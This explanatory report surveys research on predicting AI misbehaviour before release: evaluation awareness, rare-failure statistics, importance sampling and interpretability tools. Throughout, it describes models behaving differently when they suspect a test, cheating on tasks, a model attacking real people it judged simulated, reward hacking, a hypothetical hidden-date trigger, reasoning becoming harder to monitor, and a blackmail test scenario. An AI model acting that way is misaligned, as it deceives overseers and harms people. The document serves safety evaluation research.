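Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, and the results can differ widely. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows a model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asks whether each came from a test, varying the wording of the question. It includes both kinds because a model that called everything a test would recognise every test without being able to tell the difference.

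The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures separately whether a model can recognise a test when asked and whether it thinks about being tested unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also analysed whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use and how readily they did so.

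Williams and colleagues used three measures on GPT-5.2. A second copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and another searched for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model. OpenAI has found that such reasoning increased during the training of o3 and its later models, even though that training was meant to improve capabilities.

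| Measure | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Second copy judges the transcript to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". In real conversations, most of the false alarms came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

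A score near 100 per cent matters less for some tests than for others. A model that recognises a mathematics competition still has to solve the problems, but it can pass an honesty test it recognises by behaving honestly only during the test.

Simulated conversations looked much more like real ones. The second copy classified 5.1 per cent of them as tests, and the rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. In this experiment, however, GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the conversations it continued. In a real forecast those replies come from an older model, and a sufficiently capable new model might detect that they differ from what it would write.

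### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents on long tasks react to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six of the OpenAI models they studied behaved worse in the tests, although many people expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it.

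The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of programming skill, for instance, might ignore a warning to finish the job. Hsu and Arnesen checked this idea by changing what they told the agents. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but stating its true purpose raised the agents' success rate substantially, and stating a false purpose lowered it.

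A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Developers can't simply add a safety margin to a test score, because they don't know whether the score is too high or too low.

A newer model may be more sensitive to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result is also more consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding than it first appears, because a line about measuring "behaviour" partly reveals the test's purpose.

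cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the company's own investigations found Fable 5.2 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily act differently because of it. But its good behaviour there is weak evidence about real use until somebody has measured how much the suspicion matters.

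Anthropic has published little on how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. cheema notes that the company's own audit, which draws on the model's internal activity, linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the company gives hardly any estimate of how those choices changed, or by how much. A developer could estimate this by running the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal the test.

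*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured. A statement that a model "rarely shows evaluation awareness" could mean that it can't recognise tests, or only that it seldom mentions them.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would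 harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the refund agent sends a fraudster $200 because it has classified the customer as simulated, the shop still loses the money.

### Graders that rely on written reasoning

All these rates depend on the graders, some of which rely on the model's chain of thought. Williams and colleagues define a fabricated fact as a statement that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. If the model doesn't write down its doubts, the grader can't detect the fabrication.

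Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. This also affects the monitors that watch agents in use, which typically review an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the UK institute's December article, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Williams and colleagues think reasoning still generally reveals a model's intent, but warn that future models may skip steps,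 write less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not expose this problem, because the same grader produces both numbers. Suppose an old model and its successor each state something they doubt as fact in 300 of every 100,000 replies. The old model writes down its doubts in 90 per cent of those cases, so the grader counts 270. The new one does so in 45 per cent, so the grader counts 135 in the simulation and 135 again after release. To the developer, the forecast would appear accurate and the misbehaviour would appear to have halved, although its true rate had not changed.

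Developers can guard against this by checking some behaviour against records that the model doesn't write. A browser's log shows whether a search took place, whatever the reasoning contains, and a person can check a sample of factual claims against reliable sources. The shop's payment system records every refund, so staff can compare a sample with the thirty-day rule without reading the agent's reasoning.

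## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, can measure the rate of misbehaviour only if it is common enough to appear in the sample. Rarer failures can still matter. Suppose that once in 10 million conversations, the refund agent shows one customer another customer's card details. A single shop may never see this. But if the underlying model handles a billion conversations a year for thousands of shops, its supplier should expect about a hundred leaks a year.

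### What a clean test shows

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in one conversation and *n* the number of test conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when *p* is small. For the card leak and a test of a million conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095.$$

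The test therefore has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the leak.

A tester who has seen no failures can also ask how high the rate might still be. By the usual convention, she rules out any rate that would have produced at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

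Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million clean conversations, the upper limit is about three failures per million, or 3,000 per billion. To lower the limit to one in 10 million, the supplier would need 30 million clean conversations.

The true failure rate could be zero, so the limit is not a forecast. But a test without failures gives little reason to expect none in much heavier use. After a million tests without a failure, the formula used earlier for aircraft gives only about a one in a thousand chance that the next billion uses will also be free of failures.

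The rule of three also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the grading program catches only half of the leaks, the limit doubles to six per million. If the program also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms in a million conversations, and someone has to read every flagged conversation to find out whether any contains a real leak.

A large test may also contain less variety than its size suggests. A developer that runs 1,000 different prompts 1,000 times each has a million conversations but only 1,000 prompts. Even if no conversation fails, three in every thousand of the prompts customers send could still fail every time.

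### What safety engineers concluded

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft software decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone cannot show that software meets the most demanding safety requirements. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper.

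Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA and examined two possible ways around it. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, and extrapolate the trend. They found that this still takes far too much testing, because once failures have become rare, engineers may wait years for the next one.

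The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and compare their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, they will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli rejected the assumption of independence. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had reported that 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A shop that uses a second AI model to check its refund agent has the same problem, because the two models may have been trained on much of the same text and one misleading message could cause both to fail.

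The argument that testing is not enough rests on three assumptions that favour the tester: test inputs follow the same mix as real ones, the software stays the same, and someone recognises each failure. All three are doubtful for AI systems, since customers change how they use them, developers update the models, graders miss failures, and a model may recognise a test. The true failure rate can then be above the rule-of-three limit, by an amount the formula doesn't give.

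Fixing a failure through further training makes earlier clean tests weaker evidence about the new version of the model. Training a model to stop leaking card details, for example, also changes weights it uses for many other things, whereas correcting a faulty line of code usually leaves most of the program unchanged.

This conclusion applies only when testing is the sole source of evidence. Engineers who know how a system works can claim more than tests alone would support, as they do for airliners. Testers can also sometimes learn more from the same number of trials by choosing them well.

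### Testing where failures are likelier

Importance sampling means testing dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, then correcting the estimate for the difference. Suppose one customer in a thousand threatens legal action, and the shop suspects these threats make its agent leak private details. It runs 10,000 test conversations, half of them with a threat. The agent leaks details in 50 of the 5,000 conversations with threats and in none of the others.

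The shop gives each conversation a weight, which is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. For conversations with threats, the weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. For the others, it is 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by the number of tests:

$$\frac{50 \times 0.002 + 0 \times 1.998}{10{,}000} = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. An ordinary test of the same size would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any failure.

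The estimate depends heavily on the conversations without threats. If one of those had failed, it would have added 1.998/10,000 to the estimate, raising it from 1 to 21 per 100,000. Importance sampling works well only if the test concentrates on the cases where most failures occur.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a model's replies. A model that nearly always refuses a given prompt may occasionally give a harmful answer to it. To find such answers sooner, the researchers made an unsafe copy of the model by taking the difference between its average activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding it to the activations while the model wrote. To keep the replies close to what the original might produce, they also mixed the copy with the original model, or let the original finish replies that the copy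 had started.

Each harmful reply then gets a weight, as before. If the original model would write a particular reply with a probability of one in a million and the unsafe copy with a probability of one in a hundred, that reply counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. For *k* replies $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ from the unsafe copy, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

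where *p* is the original model's probability, *q* is the copy's, and *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one.

The researchers tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, they got at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. With importance sampling, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than with ordinary sampling to get a similar estimate, and could measure a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

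Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19 per cent for the most dangerous rewording. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when customers ask for the same thing in their own words.

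The smallest estimates are also unverified. The researchers checked their method against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, too few to confirm a probability of one in a million, let alone their lowest estimate, five in a trillion. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors lack, and they tested it only on single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first.

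*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which alters a model's weights instead of its activations, describes the main danger as "under-coverage", meaning that the altered model may rarely produce a kind of failure that the original is prone to. For example, a copy altered to give dangerous advice may be no more likely than the original to leak card details. The estimate will then usually be too low, but it can jump if one of the neglected failures appears, as in the shop's example.

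### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

A developer can also measure how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, and use the riskiest prompts to predict what would happen with a much larger number of prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call a prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Two prompts may both get a safe reply in a test, although one fails once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. A count of failures would be zero for both, even though their elicitation probabilities differ by a factor of a million.

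Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. It is roughly what a developer should expect from the worst of *n* prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with *p*. They then assume a pattern from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Under this assumption, the share of prompts above a high score *s* falls exponentially:

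$$\ln \Pr(\psi > s) \approx c - \frac{s}{k}.$$

Setting this share to 1/*n* and converting the score back into a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}, \qquad C = e^{-kc}.$$

The researchers estimate the constants from the ten most failure-prone prompts in the test. Here is an invented example in which the first two rows come from testing and the last two from the formula:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
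|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces −ln *Q* by a third. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failure, but according to the formula, 100,000 prompts would probably include one that fails often.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's output probabilities without drawing samples.

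The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 per cent and the factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, some must have been wrong by much more than a factor of 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

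The method did better in a smaller and more realistic experiment. The researchers drew repeated replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of the instructions. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

Many slightly risky prompts can be as dangerous as a single very risky one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 86 per cent. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to forecast this combined risk, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

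Angell and colleagues combined extrapolation with importance sampling. They estimated the risk of 30 per cent of their reworded requests and used the results to predict the worst cases among the remaining 70 per cent. The predictions were close, but the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which made the test easier than predicting the effect of requests on new subjects.

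Extrapolation assumes that the worst prompts in the sample lie on the same curve as the much worse ones outside it. The curve is fitted to only ten prompts, so a different sample may give a different forecast. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled, always from the same source. They did not study what happens when users start asking for different things.

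### Estimating small probabilities from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to calculate the probability of a rare failure from a model's internals, a problem it calls low probability estimation. A researcher starts with a model, a precise description of the inputs it will receive and a precise definition of a bad output, and has to estimate how often that output will occur even though it is too rare to find by sampling.

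*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating the probability that a model would rank a particular token first. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probability, which Wu and Hilton measured with about 4.3 billion runs, was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only as much computing power as 65,536 runs.

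One of their methods splits the final activations from each run into two parts, each of which can push the model towards the chosen token. It then combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 runs yield more than four billion combinations. Sorting the parts avoids having to check each combination. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling on the inputs did better.

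*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found serious problems with both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The method that recombined activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu propose approaching the rare event in stages. Their program finds activations that bring the model somewhat closer to choosing the token, searches near those for activations that bring it closer still, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Nine stages, each with a one in ten chance, would give a probability of one in a billion. Working in stages reduced the bias, but the errors varied more from token to token. A developer who fears missing a catastrophe more than raising a false alarm might still prefer the method that overestimates.

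ARC's newest method, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), starts with a mathematical description of the inputs. It then uses the weights to calculate how the average, spread and finer shape of the activations change from layer to layer, without running the network. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30 per cent, using about as much computing power as 5,700 ordinary runs. Sampling with that many runs would nearly always find no such events.

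But those networks had random weights and were much simpler than language models. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that the calculation begins with bell curves and tracks only the simplest departures from them. Training can make more complicated departures important, and ARC does not yet know how to identify which ones matter. It hopes the estimation method can keep a record of them and update it at each step of training.

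ARC has also organised a public contest, hosted by AIcrowd, in estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that Christiano later put the chance of a "game-changing" success at 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody can yet calculate from a large commercial model's weights how often it will leak card details.

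### New tools, new users and chosen occasions

Suppose the shop's supplier finds no leaks in a million test conversations and then lets the agent issue gift cards. Soon 1 per cent of conversations involve gift cards, and the agent leaks details in one of every thousand of those. The overall rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001,$$

or ten per million, more than three times the limit that the clean test supported. The limit may have been correct for the old conversations, but none of them involved gift cards.

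More sophisticated methods don't solve this problem by themselves. Importance sampling can give more weight to rare conversations in the old data, but not to a kind that never occurred. Extrapolation continues a curve through the worst old prompts, which contain no information about the new tool. Even a perfect calculation from the model's weights would give the failure rate only for the inputs that someone specified. The supplier can invent gift-card conversations and guess how common they will be, but the estimate will be no more accurate than that guess. The same problem arises when a new kind of user appears, such as a gang that has learned to impersonate customers.

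A model that chooses when to misbehave is even harder to test. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspapers with false dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and detect the test.

A million tests in 2026 would find no sign of the change in 2032. The test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities would be those that cause ordinary mistakes, so a curve fitted to them would not predict the change either. Researchers could make an unsafe copy that misbehaves in 2026, but the original model would have almost no chance of writing the copy's harmful replies then. The weighted estimate would therefore be close to zero, which is correct for 2026 but would not help predict what the model does in 2032.

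Hilton hopes that methods based on a model's internals could do better. Testers might not know who will be president in 2032, but they could fill in the name and other details at random, so that a few documents would pass the model's checks. Suppose the model checks three details, and each random choice has an independent one in a thousand chance of being right. All three will be right in only about one in a billion documents. In 100,000 documents, testers will probably never see the model misbehave, but they should see each check succeed about 100 times. If they could recognise the three checks inside the model and work out what happens when all of them succeed, they could discover the danger without finding a document that passes all three.

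The result would be a warning that the model has a hidden condition under which it misbehaves. It would not predict how often the model will misbehave in use, because the documents are deliberately artificial. Testers would still have to choose documents varied enough to include the hidden condition. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of a catastrophe must be strict enough that the model could not cause one by accident. Otherwise, ordinary mistakes on strange documents would also trigger the warning.

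## Looking inside a model to predict its behaviour

If a model checks the date before it misbehaves, as in Hilton's example, the check takes place in its activations, which are numbers that a developer can record but can't directly interpret. Interpretability researchers build tools that turn some of these numbers into something a person can understand. These tools help foresee a model's behaviour only if their results predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Explaining a past failure is also useful, but it is easier because a researcher who knows the outcome can often find an explanation that fits.

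| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | An activation | The probability that something chosen in advance is true |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active "features", which people then label |
| Attribution graph | A prompt and the model's next token | A diagram of which features influenced which |
| Jacobian lens | An activation | A ranked list of words it disposes the model to write |
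| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A short description in ordinary language |

### Probes and steering

The refund agent sometimes tells a customer that it has sent money when it hasn't. To build a probe for this, the shop's supplier collects activations from conversations in which the claim was false and from others in which it was true. It then fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* in

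$$P = \sigma(w\cdot h + b),$$

where *h* is the activation, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and *P* is the probability that the claim is false. This takes so little computing power that the supplier can check every conversation.

A probe can help explain past failures, and it can also flag a false claim in a conversation that nobody has read. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect this signal in real time. Detecting the behaviour as it occurs does not predict it before release, but the supplier could also run its probe during a deployment simulation. The probe might then count false claims even if the agent wrote nothing to indicate doubt.

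False alarms are a problem here too. If the agent makes a false claim in 100 of every 100,000 conversations, a probe that catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will raise about 1,100 alarms, of which only 95 are real.

A probe may also detect the wrong thing. If most of the false claims in the examples came after a confusing payment record, the supplier may have built a detector of confusing records. An activation can also correlate with a behaviour without causing it, just as Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity correlated with the brightness of the screen but did not help to set it.

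Researchers can test whether activations cause a behaviour by changing them and seeing whether the behaviour changes, which is called steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on a contrasting prompt, and subtracted that difference while the model took the tests. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

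Anyone who relied on the original score would have been too optimistic, and work on the model's internals corrected that forecast. But the 8 per cent figure, like other test scores, does not predict how often the model would misbehave in use. The subtraction might also have changed something besides the model's awareness of being tested, and Smith and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

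### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the concepts its builder thought to test for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to discover what a model represents without choosing the concepts in advance. Single units in a network often respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units in overlapping patterns.

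A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these patterns. It converts an activation *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a standard version, training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

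$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The second penalises it for using many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns. People or another model then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "customer asks again after a refusal".

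The activation an autoencoder rebuilds is never a perfect copy of the original. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates the effect of putting one layer's rebuilt activations back into a language model. The model usually becomes as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders have changed since then, but at the end of 2025 Smith and colleagues still saw significant errors and no sign that they would go away.

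DeepMind's team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, reported similarly disappointing results from comparing sparse autoencoders with standard methods on 113 datasets. The autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

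*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but work less well than probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. A supplier that does not know why its agent invents payments could use an autoencoder to get ideas, then build a probe for the most promising one. DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Anthropic was still developing them in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

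### Tracing one answer

Features show what a model represents, but not how it uses that information. An attribution graph estimates how strongly each feature influenced later features and, through them, the next token.

Anthropic used one of these graphs to investigate a strange answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the graph showed the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

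The graph explains one answer after the event, but it also suggests a prediction that the model will report whatever the tool returns when sums are too hard for it to do unaided. If the model still ignored the tool, the explanation would need revising.

Attribution graphs don't always give a usable explanation. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) estimates that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only a single token, which is a small part of what an agent produces over hundreds of steps.

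### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for identifying the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

For a layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation at one position in a text would alter the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. They average the results over positions and over a thousand prompts:

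$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. To read a new activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into a probability for each token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

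The norm function rescales the activation, $W_U$ gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading consists of the highest-ranked tokens. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, words such as "halfway" and "done" ranked highly, although neither appeared in the prompt or the reply.

The lens also gave useful clues about two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It picked out "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited errors in its training rewards, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. In some safety tests it picked out "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing the corresponding activations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

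A single word can be ambiguous, however. "Fake" might refer to the whole situation, to a document in it or to something the model is about to write. The lens also scores only single tokens, so it can miss ideas that take several. Its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text corrupt the average. They sorted activations into clusters, calculated a separate table for each and gave little weight to clusters that produced poor readings. This version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

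The research behind the lens did produce one prediction about behaviour. If a model's silent reasoning relies on representations of what it might say, then training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should also improve its behaviour when it is not interrupted. The researchers tried this, and behaviour improved even though they had not trained it directly. Removing the new representations largely reversed the gain. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change, though not how often the model would misbehave afterwards.

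### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, which both start as copies of the one under study. The "verbalizer" receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The "reconstructor" receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ close to the original, and researchers measure its success by the fraction of variance explained:

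$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code between the two models.

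The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more often right than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the text, because nobody can check a claim about what the model was "thinking" by reading the passage.

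The critical essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbalizer may invent the thoughts researchers want to monitor. Both objections are fair, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge them. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other methods.

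Some of those hypotheses led to successful predictions. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language well before it replied. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, then searched for such examples and found them. A developer could use such a discovery to predict which other languages would cause problems.

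They also predicted what would happen if they edited a description. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. With enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

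### A suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6 did not state

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its safety audit. One test places the model in an invented company, where it learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him. In one run Opus 4.6 did not, and it wrote nothing in its reasoning to suggest that the situation was a test. But one autoencoder description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

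This was weak evidence by itself, since the verbalizer might have made it up, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a repeatable measurement. They chose 50 tokens at random from the model's replies in each transcript and obtained a description of the activation at each one. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test, and a transcript counted as "aware" if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 per cent.

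They couldn't observe the model's belief directly. Instead they changed things that ought to affect it and checked whether the measurement moved as expected:

- **Tests and real use.** The measure flagged 2 of 50 coding conversations from Anthropic's own staff, and both were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.
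- **Steering.** The researchers calculated a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matching prompt that didn't. Adding it raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations, for example by turning an exam question in chemistry into a request from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences could have been chance.

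The steering result is especially persuasive because the researchers obtained the direction without using the autoencoder. If the verbalizer's remarks about tests were made up, they would be unlikely to become more common when the direction was added and rarer when it was subtracted.

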